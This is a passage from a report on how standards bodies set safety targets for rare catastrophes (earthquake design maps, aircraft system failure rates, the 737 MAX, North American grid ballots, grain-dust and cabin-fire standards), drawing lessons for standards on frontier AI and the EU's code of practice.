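As a simplified example, suppose that the mapped shaking has a 2 per cent chance of being exceeded in 50 years, or 1 in 2,475 a year, and that the yearly probability of exceeding a given level of shaking falls as the kth power of that level. The integral equals the probability of exceeding the mapped shaking multiplied by exp(−1.28βk + β²k²/2). If k is 2, so that shaking twice as strong is four times as rare, the multiplier is 0.46. The chance of collapse is then about 1 in 5,300 a year, or 0.93 per cent in 50 years. About two-fifths of that risk comes from shaking weaker than the mapped level, which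 is less dangerous but more frequent.

### From the target to a design force

Luco and colleagues applied the full method to a site near Memphis, Tennessee, in a zone of rare but very large earthquakes. For a short building there, the existing map gave shaking of 1.29g, the level with a 2 per cent chance of being exceeded in 50 years. A building designed for that level would have a 0.7 per cent chance of collapse in the same period. To reach the target of 1 per cent, they lowered the design value to 1.04g.

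A site in the San Francisco Bay Area needed the opposite correction. At the mapped value of 1.38g, the chance of collapse was 1.1 per cent, so they raised the value to 1.44g. Both sites were equally likely to experience shaking stronger than their mapped levels. Their collapse risks differed mainly because moderately strong shaking is relatively more common in California.

An engineer designing a building never has to calculate these probabilities. The engineer looks up the mapped value and takes two-thirds of it, because the committee judged from experience that buildings have a margin of at least 1.5 against collapse. For Memphis, that gives 0.69g for a building on rock. The engineer then divides by a factor that represents how far the frame can bend without breaking, which is 8 for the toughest steel frames. The frame must therefore resist a sideways force of about 8.7 per cent of the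 building's weight, which for a 5,000-tonne building is the weight of about 430 tonnes. Under the old map it would have been about 540 tonnes.

A city official can check the drawings against that force, even though nobody can check the 1 per cent by watching the building. A committee can therefore pursue a rare-event target and still write verifiable requirements, by doing the probabilistic work once, when it draws the map, and requiring the builder to meet only the resulting number. Some uncertainty remains, because a different collapse curve would give a different map.

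Engineers can't quickly check the target against the record of real buildings either. Ten thousand buildings that just met it would suffer two collapses a year on average. But if they were all in one city, centuries might pass without a collapse before a single earthquake brought down hundreds. The maps also depend on scientists knowing where large earthquakes can start, and the tsunami method used at Fukushima lacked that kind of knowledge.

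### Disputes over the earthquake target

Luco and colleagues chose 1 per cent because existing designs in the western states already had an average collapse risk of about that level, which probably made agreement easier. The committee didn't derive the figure from what the public would tolerate. Adopting the target changed design values by less than 15 per cent in most of the country, and lowered them by up to about 30 per cent near Memphis, around Charleston in South Carolina and on the Oregon coast. A target that made most cities pay much more would have been a harder test of consensus.

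An earlier change came closer to such a test. Until 1997 the maps were loosely based on shaking with a 10 per cent chance of being exceeded in 50 years, or about 1 in 475 a year. Critics argued that this was not cautious enough for the central and eastern states, where severe earthquakes are rare. The drafters moved to a 2 per cent chance in 50 years, which made the mapped shaking about five times as rare. They also introduced the two-thirds factor, which offset part of the increase. Even so, the drafters agreed by consensus to make the rules stricter because of disasters that few people in those states had experienced.

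Coastal California is an exception to the 1 per cent target. Near known active faults, the committee caps the mapped shaking at what a typical large earthquake on the fault would produce, because it judged that the probabilistic value would be unrealistically high. The capped value can be as little as 0.4 times the uncapped one. In the simplified example above, halving the design value would raise the chance of collapse in 50 years from 0.93 to about 3.7 per cent. *Risk-targeted alternatives to deterministic ground motion caps in U.S. seismic provisions* (2020) describes growing criticism of the caps, because they leave some places at higher risk and because scientists find it hard to define a typical earthquake on a fault. It sets out two ways to phase out the caps, one of which would accept a slightly higher risk of collapse nationwide.

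The collapse curve is also open to dispute. ASCE 7 uses one general curve for very different places, and *Modifications to risk-targeted seismic design maps for subduction and near-fault hazards* (2015) reports that it may understate the danger where the geology differs from that of the places used to develop it. Luco and colleagues found that changing β to 0.6 or 1.0 made little difference to the maps overall, which were more sensitive to the assumption of a 10 per cent chance of collapse at the mapped shaking.

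These disputes are about known quantities, so a committee can narrow them. At a 2017 workshop (NIBS, 2017), 62 participants heard a presentation on acceptable risk and took straw votes on how the maps should change. The results went to the committee preparing formal proposals. People who disagreed about the target could at least see how much each option would change the design value for a given city.

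Government did much of the work that made this possible. USGS supplied the hazard curves, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency paid for much of the engineering research. A group under the Building Seismic Safety Council, a consensus body of many organisations, prepared the proposals, and the members voted on them before they went to ASCE 7. According to NEHRP (2012), the new maps then entered the 2012 edition of the International Building Code, the model code that most American municipalities use.

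Committees can choose much stricter targets where the consequences are worse. ASCE 43-05, a seismic standard for nuclear facilities, gives engineers a factor for designing structures to a specified failure probability, such as 1 in 100,000 a year, which is about 20 times stricter than the target for ordinary buildings. Earthquake standards are therefore the clearest evidence that consensus bodies can write requirements for improbable disasters.

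### One in a billion flight hours

In aviation, the regulator set the target and committees wrote the methods for meeting it. A US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rule, updated in FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), requires that any catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems be extremely improbable and not result from a single failure. A failure is catastrophic if it would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Separate guidance, FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), puts "extremely improbable" at about one in a billion per flight hour or less.

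The figure goes back to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours and that faults in aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them. That set a combined limit for system faults of one in 10 million flight hours. Checking that total for every aircraft would have been impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 possible catastrophic failures and allowed each a hundredth of the total, or one in a billion.

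The target therefore rests on a rough accident rate and a guessed round number. If an aircraft had 300 such failures and each only just met the limit, their total would be three times what the British regulators intended. The FAA adopted the approach in 1982. It has kept the values because it considers the resulting safety acceptable, but warns that they aren't a goal for the accident rate.

No practical test could prove a one-in-a-billion chance of failure, so the FAA instead accepts methods written by committees at SAE International, an engineering association, and RTCA, an American aviation standards organisation. A manufacturer may propose another method. SAE's guidelines cover developing aircraft systems and assessing their safety, and RTCA's cover software and electronic hardware. EUROCAE (2023), a European body, says it wrote the current safety guidelines jointly with SAE.

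A safety assessment starts with a list of every way the aircraft's systems might fail. Engineers rate how bad each failure would be, and the rating determines how rare that failure has to be.

| Rating | Typical effect | Highest probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possible injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
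| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

The engineers then calculate the probability from the failure rates of individual parts. Suppose that losing all the flight computers would be catastrophic and that each computer fails once in 10,000 hours. If failures are independent, two computers fail in the same hour once in 100 million hours, which is ten times too often. Three fail together once in a trillion hours, which is rare enough.

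The ban on single failures protects against mistakes in that calculation. Manufacturers must assume that any one part can fail on any flight, however reliable it is. The FAA also counts a set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show they are independent. If one power fault could disable all three computers, the FAA would normally reject the design, even if the fault seemed extremely unlikely. A committee on AI could write a similar rule without knowing any failure rates, for example that no single wrong decision by a model may be enough to disconnect a power grid.

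The FAA exempts some emergency equipment, such as evacuation slides, from its probability limits because evacuations vary too much for anyone to calculate the probabilities. It requires particular design features or reliability tests instead. Its definition of outside events that might affect an aircraft excludes sabotage. The method is therefore of little use against deliberate attacks, which matter greatly for AI systems that could help people make weapons.

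Consensus was slow here too. A member of the SAE committee told Aerospace America that the two main guidelines, at about 115 and 331 pages, took so long to agree on because they were huge. The FAA was hardly faster. An advisory group recommended changes to the safety rule in 2010, and the FAA adopted the revised rule in 2024, along with new guidance to replace a version from 1988.

Daniels and Tudor's count of airliner losses showed a good safety record, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the standards, because better engines, training and air traffic control have also made flying safer. The count also leaves out the Boeing 737 MAX, whose software met requirements that were dangerous.

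### The 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had an automatic function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor showed it was too high relative to the oncoming air. On 29 October 2018, a faulty reading from one sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes. The pilots countered it repeatedly before they lost control, and all 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019, a similar failure brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight and killed 157 people.

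Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate by mistake. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US accident investigator, Boeing rated that failure only as "major". The rating relied on Boeing's assumption that pilots would quickly recognise the problem, counteract it without exceptional skill and follow a memorised procedure. FAA rules and guidance allowed these assumptions.

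Boeing's pilots tested the failure in a simulator, but the test reproduced only the movement of the tail surface that pushes the nose down. A bad sensor reading also makes the control column shake and sets off warnings that the speed and altitude readings disagree. Boeing didn't simulate these, so its pilots had a much easier problem to diagnose than the crews of the two flights.

The rating greatly affected how often the failure was allowed to happen. A major failure is allowed once in 100,000 flight hours, and a catastrophic one once in a billion. In a fleet of 400 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year, or 1.2 million hours in total, that would be about 12 major failures a year, or one catastrophic failure in about 830 years. Twelve failures a year might be tolerable if the pilots always recover. If they fail to recover even one time in 20, the fleet would lose an aircraft about every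 20 months.

The rating also decided whether the design could depend on one sensor, because the ban on single failures applies only to failures rated catastrophic. After the crashes, Boeing changed MCAS to use both sensors. The FAA told Congress that MCAS wouldn't operate if their readings differed by 5.5 degrees or more, and would normally operate only once (Shepardson, 2019).

The same Lion Air aircraft had suffered the same fault on its previous flight. That crew eventually switched off the motor that moved the tail surface and flew on to their destination. The analysis had therefore treated an uncertain response by the pilots as certain. The FAA and industry had warned in a joint study in 2002 that no method existed for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design, and that the existing ways of judging such errors weren't very satisfactory. Manufacturers kept using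 much the same assumptions for 16 years.

The FAA still considers it infeasible to put a probability on crew errors. But in its 2024 guidance, it tells manufacturers to verify, with advice from pilots and human performance specialists, that pilots will recognise a warning and have a reasonable chance of acting in time. If they might not, the manufacturer must consider the consequences and may have to change the design.

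The NTSB traced the assumptions to the regulator's rules and guidance, and didn't blame the SAE or RTCA committees. So the 737 MAX isn't evidence that consensus produces weak standards, but it does show that a demanding numerical target can fail to protect people when the analysis behind it omits part of the danger. An AI standard that relied on a human operator to stop a misbehaving agent could fail in the same way. To reduce that risk, a committee could require developers to test the operator under realistic conditions, with all the other alarms that the agent's failure would set off.

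### What the three cases had that AI lacks

Committees succeeded in these industries with a good deal of help. The table compares the conditions they worked under with those of frontier AI.

| Condition | Boilers | Earthquakes | Aircraft | Frontier AI today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure data | Over 100 explosions a year | Few collapses of modern buildings, but long records of earthquakes | Accidents, incidents and failures of parts | Not met: no catastrophes to count, and patchy reports of smaller incidents |
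| Physical theory | Strength of metal under pressure | How the ground shakes and how frames bend | Flight, wear and electronics | Not met: no theory reliably predicts a model's behaviour in new situations |
| Who set the target | A committee wrote the rules and states made them law | A committee, using government maps | Regulators | Not met: developers mostly set their own limits |
| Who inspected | Insurers and state inspectors | Local building officials | Manufacturers, with review by the regulator | Partly met: outsiders test some models but can seldom stop a release |
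| Who bore the loss | Owners, workers and insurers | Owners, occupants and insurers | Passengers, crews, airlines and manufacturers | Partly met: developers could be ruined, but outsiders would suffer most of the harm |

The earthquake case shows that a committee can write requirements against a catastrophe without a record of one. Almost no building designed to the current maps has been through the earthquake it was designed for. Engineers could still estimate the chance of collapse by combining how often severe shaking occurs with how likely a building is to fail in it, because they had separate evidence for each.

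One could split the risk of AI misuse in the same way, into the number of serious attempts a year and the chance that an attempt gets through the safeguards. If testers find that chance to be 1 per cent, the expected number of successes is one per century with one serious attempt a year, and one per year with 100. Seismologists can use centuries of records to narrow their estimates of how often earthquakes occur, but nobody has a comparable record of attempts to build weapons with AI. Attackers, unlike earthquakes, also adapt to safeguards.

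A committee could still set a target for the second number, the chance that safeguards fail against a specified attack. ASCE 7 relies on a similar target, a 10 per cent chance of collapse given a specified level of shaking. An AI standard might describe a team of five experts with a month of access and allow at most a 10 per cent chance that such a team succeeds. If about 30 such teams tried independently and all failed, that would support the claim with 95 per cent confidence. Arranging that many attempts would be expensive but not impossible. The committee would have to decide how strong an attack to prepare for, as the drafters of the earthquake maps had to decide how severe an earthquake to design for.

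Government agencies could help with that decision. USGS gives the earthquake committee hazard estimates that no builder has paid for. A public body with access to intelligence on terrorism and to unreleased models could do the same for AI. Without such a body, the committee would depend for its evidence on the developers who would have to pay for any safeguards it required.

Insurers are less likely to fill the gap. Hartford could pay for 170 explosions a year out of premiums, and it learned about boilers from each claim. An insurer, like a developer, can't lose more than it has, so its premiums for a catastrophic outbreak would reflect only the part of the loss it could pay. Those premiums would give a developer far too little reason to prevent the rest of the loss.

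## Direct comparisons: power-grid ballots, and public against private safety standards

The boiler code's success can't show how much consensus contributed, because we can't see what would have happened with a different committee. Two comparisons come closer to an experiment. In the North American power industry, voters accepted one standard and rejected another within a few weeks, although both were meant to protect the grid from extreme weather. The political scientist Ross Cheit compared private and government safety standards for the same hazards.

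### How the power industry votes

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards for the large power plants and transmission lines of the United States and Canada. In the United States these standards are mandatory, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) has to approve each one. FERC can order NERC to write or change a standard, but NERC does the drafting and puts its drafts to a ballot of the industry and other interested parties.

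Voters belong to ten segments: transmission owners, regional grid operators, companies that supply consumers, utilities that depend on other companies' transmission lines, generators, power marketers, large electricity users, small electricity users, government bodies, and the regional organisations that help NERC enforce its standards. A segment with ten or more voters has a weight of one, and a smaller segment has a weight of one-tenth per voter. NERC calculates the share of votes in favour in each segment, then takes the weighted average across segments. A standard passes if that average is at least two-thirds.

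This formula stops a crowded segment from outvoting the others, but a utility that owns power lines, power plants and a retail business can vote in several segments. Four of the ten segments have never had enough voters for full weight, and the two for electricity users are chronically short of members, according to NERC's *Request for Feedback* (2025), a task force's paper on reforming the process. If six segments have full weight and the other four have five voters each, the total weight is eight, and the four segments in which a large utility typically votes (transmission, supply, generation and marketing) have half of it. Those four can block a standard that everyone else supports if slightly more than two-thirds of the votes in each are negative.

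Until 2023, NERC's rules required it to keep its ANSI accreditation. NERC dropped that requirement but kept most of ANSI's framework for ballots, so its experience is relevant to other American consensus standards, including the planned one on frontier AI.

### The cold-weather standard

In February 2021 a winter storm froze power plants and disrupted gas supplies in Texas and the south-central United States. Grid operators had to cut off customers to keep the system running. More than 4.5 million people lost power and at least 210 died. The industry had known since at least 2011 that power plants needed protection from the cold, according to FERC's *Order Approving Extreme Cold Weather Reliability Standard EOP-012-2 and Directing Modification* (2024). Another freeze caused problems in 2018, and another storm followed in 2022. Voters therefore had a recent disaster and several earlier warnings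 to consider.

NERC responded with EOP-012, a standard for power plant owners. Each owner calculates an extreme cold temperature for each plant from local weather records. An existing plant must be able to run at that temperature, or its owner must have a plan to correct the problem. A plant that enters service in October 2027 or later must be able to run at that temperature for 12 hours in a 20-mile-an-hour wind. In some circumstances, an owner can declare a constraint that excuses it from a protective measure.

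FERC approved the first version in February 2023 but objected that owners could excuse themselves by citing "technical, commercial, or operational constraints" that the standard didn't define. It gave NERC a year to tighten the text. Voters rejected the second version twice. In December 2023 the chair of NERC's board, Ken DeFontes, said that if another ballot failed, the board would have to use a special rule to meet FERC's demands (Utility Dive, 2023). NERC shortened its usual procedure to fit in a third ballot, which passed. It filed the standard on its deadline, 16 February 2024.

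FERC approved that version in June 2024 but still found the exemptions too vague, and gave NERC nine months to make five changes. Voters rejected the first draft of the third version. The second draft won only 44.54 per cent in December 2024, about two percentage points more. NERC (2025) announced the following month that its board had invoked Section 321 of its rules, which lets the board adopt a standard FERC has ordered if the ballots fail to produce one. The standards committee prepared a new text with staff and members of the original drafting team. After about six weeks of public comment, the board adopted it on 4 April 2025.

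The board had held this power for more than a decade before first using it in 2024, on a standard for keeping solar plants, wind farms and batteries running through grid disturbances. It used the power a second time for the cold-weather standard. Both times, FERC had ordered a standard to address a pressing risk and the voters hadn't agreed on one.

The third version received 44.54 per cent, so it would have failed under a simple majority as well as under the two-thirds threshold. In the voting model, a supermajority rule blocks requirements that the median member supports, but here the median voter appears to have opposed the draft, at least after weighting.

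### Who voted no, and why

Power-plant owners would pay for most of the protection, but generators are only one segment. Even if every generator had voted no, only about half of the remaining weighted vote would have been in favour, well short of two-thirds. So there must have been opposition in other segments too, although many voters in those segments may have worked for utilities that also own power plants.

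In their arguments to FERC, the two sides disagreed about the second version's cost exemption, which let an owner skip a measure that it couldn't implement at "reasonable cost". A council of regional grid operators, who have to maintain the power supply when plants freeze, argued that the exemption gave owners far too much discretion and that nobody could audit it. The council wanted to remove the exemption and let owners recover the expense through electricity prices. A group of utilities called TAPS replied that without a cost exemption the standard would require protection at any price, however unjustified.

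NERC's more serious objection to removing the exemption was that owners might close plants or keep them offline in cold weather. Suppose ten plants of 300 megawatts each have a 40 per cent chance of failing in a severe freeze, so they supply 1,800 megawatts on average. Freeze protection cuts the chance to 10 per cent, which raises each plant's average supply from 180 to 270 megawatts. If the cost leads owners to close three plants, the other seven supply 1,890 megawatts, slightly more than before. If four plants close, the other six supply 1,620 megawatts, and the rule has made a blackout more likely.

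NERC's drafters also didn't want to require technology unproven in a similar climate, and FERC agreed. So the opponents had reasonable arguments about cost and feasibility. The complaint about vagueness is harder to interpret because the grid operators who made it wanted a stricter standard, so a "no" vote could come from someone who thought a draft was too weak.

Objections to vague wording probably don't explain most of the votes. The second version passed with the phrase "reasonable cost", but the third, which FERC had ordered NERC to make more precise, failed. This makes more sense if many voters valued the discretion that the vague wording gave them. But Utility Dive reports that NERC told FERC it didn't expect the changes in the final text to have a significant practical impact, so cost alone may not explain the result either. Some voters may have been tired of revising the same standard,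 or may have voted no in protest because they expected the board to adopt something anyway. The threat of board action preceded a yes vote in January 2024 and a no vote that December, so its effect is unclear.

### The extreme-weather standard that passed

In November 2024, while the ballot on the third version was under way, voters approved TPL-008-1, which FERC had ordered in June 2023. This standard requires the organisations that plan the transmission network to account for extreme heat and cold. *NERC Reliability Standard Balloting Summary* (2025), kept by New York's reliability council (NYSRC), lists 73.71 per cent in favour of TPL-008-1 and 44.54 per cent in favour of EOP-012-3.

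The two ballots had the same threshold, weighting formula and regulator, and much the same pool of eligible voters, but they differed in who would bear the burden. TPL-008-1 mainly requires planners to study the network and prepare for problems, whereas EOP-012 requires plant owners to modify equipment or justify not doing so. NERC had a similar experience with two companion standards to EOP-012, which cover how grid operators forecast demand and decide whom to cut off in a cold emergency. They didn't require anyone to protect a power plant from freezing, and nobody filed a comment or protest when they reached FERC, according to FERC's *Order Approving Extreme Cold Weather Reliability Standards EOP-011-4 and TOP-002-5* (2024).

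The comparison is imperfect because TPL-008-1 had been through more revision. Voters rejected it at least twice before passing its fourth draft, and RTO Insider's *Cold Weather Standard Fails Second Ballot* reported that commenters thought the drafters hadn't fully dealt with earlier criticisms. The third version of EOP-012 might also have passed after two more drafts, as the second version did on its third ballot. But if support had kept rising by only two percentage points per ballot, it would have taken about 11 more ballots to reach two-thirds.

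### What FERC accepted and what NERC changed

FERC approved the board's text in September 2025, more than four and a half years after the 2021 storm. It brought the text into force on 1 October, earlier than NERC had proposed, so that it would apply that winter. The process had already produced some protection through an earlier standard that required plant owners to have written plans for cold weather. FERC approved that standard in August 2021, and it later became mandatory. NERC believes that better preparation helped the grid get through more recent storms.

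The final text is stricter than the second version. It replaces "reasonable cost" with a list of permitted exemptions, and the regional bodies that enforce the standard must approve each one. Owners must review their exemptions every three years instead of every five. After a plant freezes, the owner must correct the problem there before the next December.

EOP-012-3 still lets an owner skip a measure if its cost would make an existing plant close early without an acceptable replacement, or make the owner cancel a new plant. The Union of Concerned Scientists and the council of grid operators called these cost exemptions subjective. The Union also warned that some of the bodies vouching for other exemptions might belong to the same company as the plant. FERC's *Order Approving Extreme Cold Weather Reliability Standard EOP-012-3 and Directing Data Collection* (2025) rejected further changes,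 mainly because the industry had been working on the standard since 2021 and needed certainty. FERC instead ordered NERC to report every two years, from October 2026 to October 2034, on how many exemptions owners request and how the exemptions affect reliability.

Bypassing the ballot ended the deadlock but did not produce the strictest possible rule. The board's drafters built on the earlier text, consulted the same industry and faced the same uncertainty about plant closures. A government or standards body that took over a stalled AI standard would probably face similar pressures, particularly if it depended on developers for information.

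NERC has since set out to change how it writes standards. The task force found that the pool of registered voters had shrunk by 15 per cent between 2017 and 2024 and included only a small share of eligible organisations. Reforms in 2023 had saved only a modest amount of time. In February 2026 the board accepted a larger set of changes, including a twice-yearly review of priorities, a simpler ballot and faster routes for some standards (Mitchell, *NERC's MSPP Initiative Moves from Recommendation to Implementation*). WIRAB (2026), an advisory body for the western states, had suggested straw polls before formal ballots, so that drafters could learn sooner where the opposition was. NERC was still putting the reforms into practice in mid-2026, so their effect on disputed standards isn't known yet.

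### Cheit's four pairs

The grid ballots allow a comparison of two standards under the same procedure, whereas Cheit's *Setting Safety Standards* (1990) compares different procedures for the same hazard. Cheit looked for cases where a private organisation and a federal agency had each written its own safety standard. Such cases were rare because federal agencies regulated far fewer things than private bodies did, and the two seldom covered the same things. He also interviewed 72 people and attended a meeting of one private committee.

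| Hazard | Private standard | Government standard |
|---|---|---|
| Dust explosions in grain elevators | National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) | Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) |
| Fires in aircraft cabins | NFPA | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) |
| Fires from woodstoves | Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a testing company | Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) |
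| Dangers of gas space heaters | An ANSI committee run by the gas industry's testing laboratories | CPSC |

Cheit chose private organisations with good reputations to see how well private standard-setting could work at its best. He left out standards written by trade associations alone, a criterion that would have excluded most of the American Petroleum Institute's standards. The sample is therefore small and favours private standards. The pairs may also be unusual, because an organisation may write a different standard if it knows that another is working on the same hazard.

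Cheit partly confirmed the common belief that government standards are stricter than private ones, but he also found private requirements that were strict, sometimes unreasonably so. Private bodies tended to start early and keep revising, whereas agencies tended to act after a disaster and write one rule that they didn't revisit. Starting early is a considerable advantage when a failure has no past cases.

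### Dust in grain elevators

Grain elevators are buildings for lifting and storing grain. The dust inside them explodes easily, and a layer a hundredth of an inch thick is enough to spread a small explosion through the whole building. From 1976 to 1987, American grain-handling facilities had 273 explosions, which killed 146 people. In one week of December 1977, five explosions killed 59 people.

NFPA is a membership organisation whose volunteer committees write fire codes. It started work on a standard after explosions in 1919 and 1921, more than 50 years before OSHA considered one. Insurers were the largest group on the committee when Cheit studied it, and grain companies also had seats. Yet the standard's main rule on cleaning was that "dust shall be removed concurrently with operations". After the 1977 explosions, OSHA tried to use the standard to penalise careless operators and lost almost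 every case on appeal, partly because the wording was too vague.

Committee members told Cheit that science didn't justify a specific limit on dust. He was unconvinced, because the same standard called for cleaning grain dryers every 168 hours, a figure the committee chose because it is the number of hours in a week. He thought fear of lawsuits was a better explanation. The two largest explosions of 1977 had led to settlements of about $25 million each, and a victim's lawyer could have used a precise limit to prove negligence. The ISO/IEC rule on verifiability would prohibit such vague wording, but companies would still have a reason to want it, and the committee could leave out the requirement altogether.

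OSHA set a limit of one-eighth of an inch in the most dangerous areas. This was a real requirement, although a National Academy of Sciences panel had suggested a limit eight times stricter. OSHA's consultants estimated yearly benefits of $286 million, while estimates of the yearly cost ranged from $113 million to $240 million. Cheit thought the rule was probably worthwhile, even though its benefits might not exceed its costs. The rule took ten years, and a court then told OSHA to reconsider whether the cleaning requirements were affordable.

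The private standard was stricter on technical matters. It required electrical equipment that could withstand far more dust than some areas would contain, which Cheit attributed to the caution of fire engineers. In 1980 the committee also made several controls on sparks and overheating compulsory in new facilities. Some members admitted privately that they had hoped this would prevent the OSHA rule. The committee resisted rules on how managers ran existing elevators, which would have cost the most to comply with.

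### Fire in aircraft cabins

Cabin fires are closer to the kind of failure that concerns AI researchers, because they are very rare and can kill most of the people on board. A fire on a Brazilian airliner killed 124 people near Paris in 1973, and another on an Air Canada flight killed 23 in Cincinnati in 1983. Cheit reports that the Air Canada fire caused the first recorded deaths from an in-flight cabin fire in the United States.

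Within two years of the second fire, the FAA issued a rule requiring smoke detectors in lavatories, automatic extinguishers in their waste bins and more hand-held extinguishers in the cabin. The FAA calculated that the benefits would be 3.1 times the costs, assuming that two catastrophic fires would otherwise happen every ten years. With so few past cases, that assumption was little more than a guess. If only one fire would have happened every ten years, the ratio could be about 1.6. Cheit doubted several other assumptions and thought the benefits probably didn't exceed the costs.

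NFPA had adopted a standard for aircraft fire extinguishers in 1956, 17 years before the fire near Paris. The 1984 revision required more extinguishers than the FAA did and banned a type that the FAA still allowed. The committee included airline representatives, but Cheit found little disagreement over the number of extinguishers and no objections based on cost. The airlines did resist detailed crew-training rules, which would have been a recurring expense, so the committee recommended practice on live fires rather than requiring it.

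The standard is weaker evidence than it seems that a consensus committee can write strict rules against a rare disaster. Cheit found no evidence that airlines or aircraft manufacturers used it, and the FAA official who drafted the government rule didn't know the standard existed. Companies have little reason to fight a requirement they can ignore. AI committees could likewise write a demanding standard on catastrophic risk that no frontier developer applies.

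### Woodstoves and the role of testing

Woodstoves show that a private standard can also have force without government backing. UL had written a standard for the stoves, and the CPSC added a rule on labeling them. UL's standard was fairly strict in several respects, and manufacturers complied with it better than with the government's rule. Building codes and insurers required compliance, and UL tested the products itself. UL's own engineers wrote the standard, so the case is better evidence about independent testing than about consensus.

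Neither standard dealt properly with the main danger, the build-up of flammable tar in chimneys, which caused about 60 per cent of woodstove fires. The amount of tar depends on the stove, the fuel and how the owner burns it. Cheit found that private bodies were generally reluctant to deal with misuse by consumers, partly because of liability law. AI developers may have a similar reason to avoid requirements on what malicious users do with a model.

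### Consensus, membership and enforcement

Four of the standards show how the result varied with who would pay and whether they would have to comply.

| Standard | Who would bear most of the burden | How binding it was | What the participants agreed to |
|---|---|---|---|
| EOP-012-3 | Power-plant owners | Mandatory | Rejected it, with 44.54% in favour |
| TPL-008-1 | Transmission planners | Mandatory | Approved it, with 73.71% in favour |
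| NFPA on grain dust | Grain companies | Voluntary, but courts and OSHA could cite it | A vague rule on cleaning |
| NFPA on aircraft extinguishers | Airlines | Voluntary, with no sign of use | More extinguishers than the FAA required |

Consensus procedures alone can't explain these differences. NERC's two ballots used the same rule and had opposite results, and the two NFPA committees belonged to the same organisation. The results fit better with the explanation that participants resist a requirement if they would have to pay for it and couldn't easily avoid it. The procedure still matters because it determines how much resistance it takes to stop a draft.

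Weak enforcement affects a standard's text as well as compliance with it. As with API's standards, the prospect of legal force gives companies more reason to oppose strict wording, whereas they can accept a strict voluntary standard because they don't have to follow it. This complicates the case for giving AI standards legal force. The EU's presumption of conformity, for example, makes a standard's wording matter more to developers, who then have more reason to fight over it.

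Outside pressure partly offset the resistance. NERC's second version passed a few weeks before FERC's deadline, and NFPA tightened its rules on sparks as OSHA prepared to regulate. When pressure wasn't enough, Section 321 of NERC's rules allowed its board to act without the voters. ISO and IEC have no similar rule, and no regulator can order them to write a standard.

None of these cases involves a consensus body in which few participants would pay for a binding requirement. An ISO committee might be such a body, since most countries have no frontier developer. The grid ballots would allow an easier test. NERC publishes each organisation's vote, so a researcher could recount the ballot on EOP-012-3 without the companies that own power plants. If approval among the remaining voters reached two-thirds, that would suggest that membership was the main obstacle. If it didn't, the objections to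 the draft must have persuaded voters who had much less to lose from it.

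## Rules for frontier AI written outside consensus bodies

Governments and companies have begun to write rules for frontier AI without a consensus procedure. If they have required things that ISO and IEC haven't, the consensus procedure is probably part of the problem, but if they have struggled to write the same requirements, the difficulty is more with the subject itself.

### The EU's code of practice

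The AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means the most capable ones. It called for a code of practice, due by May 2025, to spell out those duties. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marta Ziosi, first author of the comparison between company frameworks and ISO standards.

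More than a thousand companies, academics, campaign groups and others commented on successive drafts, and the experts decided what to change. Nobody voted, and no objector could hold up the text through sustained opposition. Model providers had separate workshops with the drafters, which Corporate Europe Observatory criticised as privileged access. The work ran from the end of September 2024 to 10 July 2025, a little over nine months, and finished ten weeks late. JTC 21, by comparison, needed 38 months for its first requested standard.

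Companies could still refuse to sign the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The drafters therefore had to consider what companies would accept, much as a committee chair must consider later ballots. But one company's refusal doesn't stop the code from applying to others, whereas enough negative votes in ISO defeat a standard for everyone. A company that doesn't sign must also still meet its duties under the Act. According to GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, the code informs how the Commission judges the alternative methods these companies use.

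### What the code requires on severe risks

Under the safety and security chapter, every provider of such a model must assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and large-scale harmful manipulation. The provider must define risk tiers in advance, based on what a model can do, and leave a safety margin. If the risk is unacceptable, the provider must withhold the model or reduce the risk before release. Outside evaluators must normally test the model too, and the provider must send a report to the Commission's AI Office by the time of release. After release, it must report serious incidents, within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and within ten days for a death.

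ISO/IEC 42001 allows a developer whose model might help someone make a biological weapon to set its own risk criteria and keep the results private. The code requires that developer to list biological weapons as a risk and show a regulator its reasoning. Rule-writers can therefore require specific work on named catastrophes, even with no past cases to learn from.

The code does much less to settle how much risk is acceptable. Suppose one provider holds back any model that completes at least 20 per cent of a set of laboratory-planning tasks, and another holds back only models that complete at least 60 per cent. Both have a measurable tier, but the code has no common figure for judging which is right. GovAI found that providers' biological evaluations are hard to compare because methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. The evaluations also focus on ordinary public release and cover other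 arrangements, such as special access for trusted users, less consistently.

In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (2026), Martino Lena argues that providers still partly define what "frontier" and "safety" mean and decide when they have tested enough. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make those decisions visible without dictating them.

The code sets no common limit on acceptable risk, which leaves it close to ISO/IEC 42001 on this point. Perhaps nobody knew how to justify a limit, or perhaps companies wouldn't have signed a code that contained one. The published text is consistent with either explanation.

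Fast drafting also left some requirements unclear. One of the code's commitments requires providers to assign four kinds of responsibility for risk, give enough resources to the people responsible, and promote a "healthy risk culture". More than a year after the code came out, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) used three methods of legal interpretation to work out what this commitment means, and gave a detailed checklist for assigning responsibilities. Under ISO/IEC's verifiability clause, a committee would have had to remove "healthy" during drafting, then either write the checklist before publication or drop the requirement, and dropping it could have been a real loss.

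### Whether a standard will replace the code

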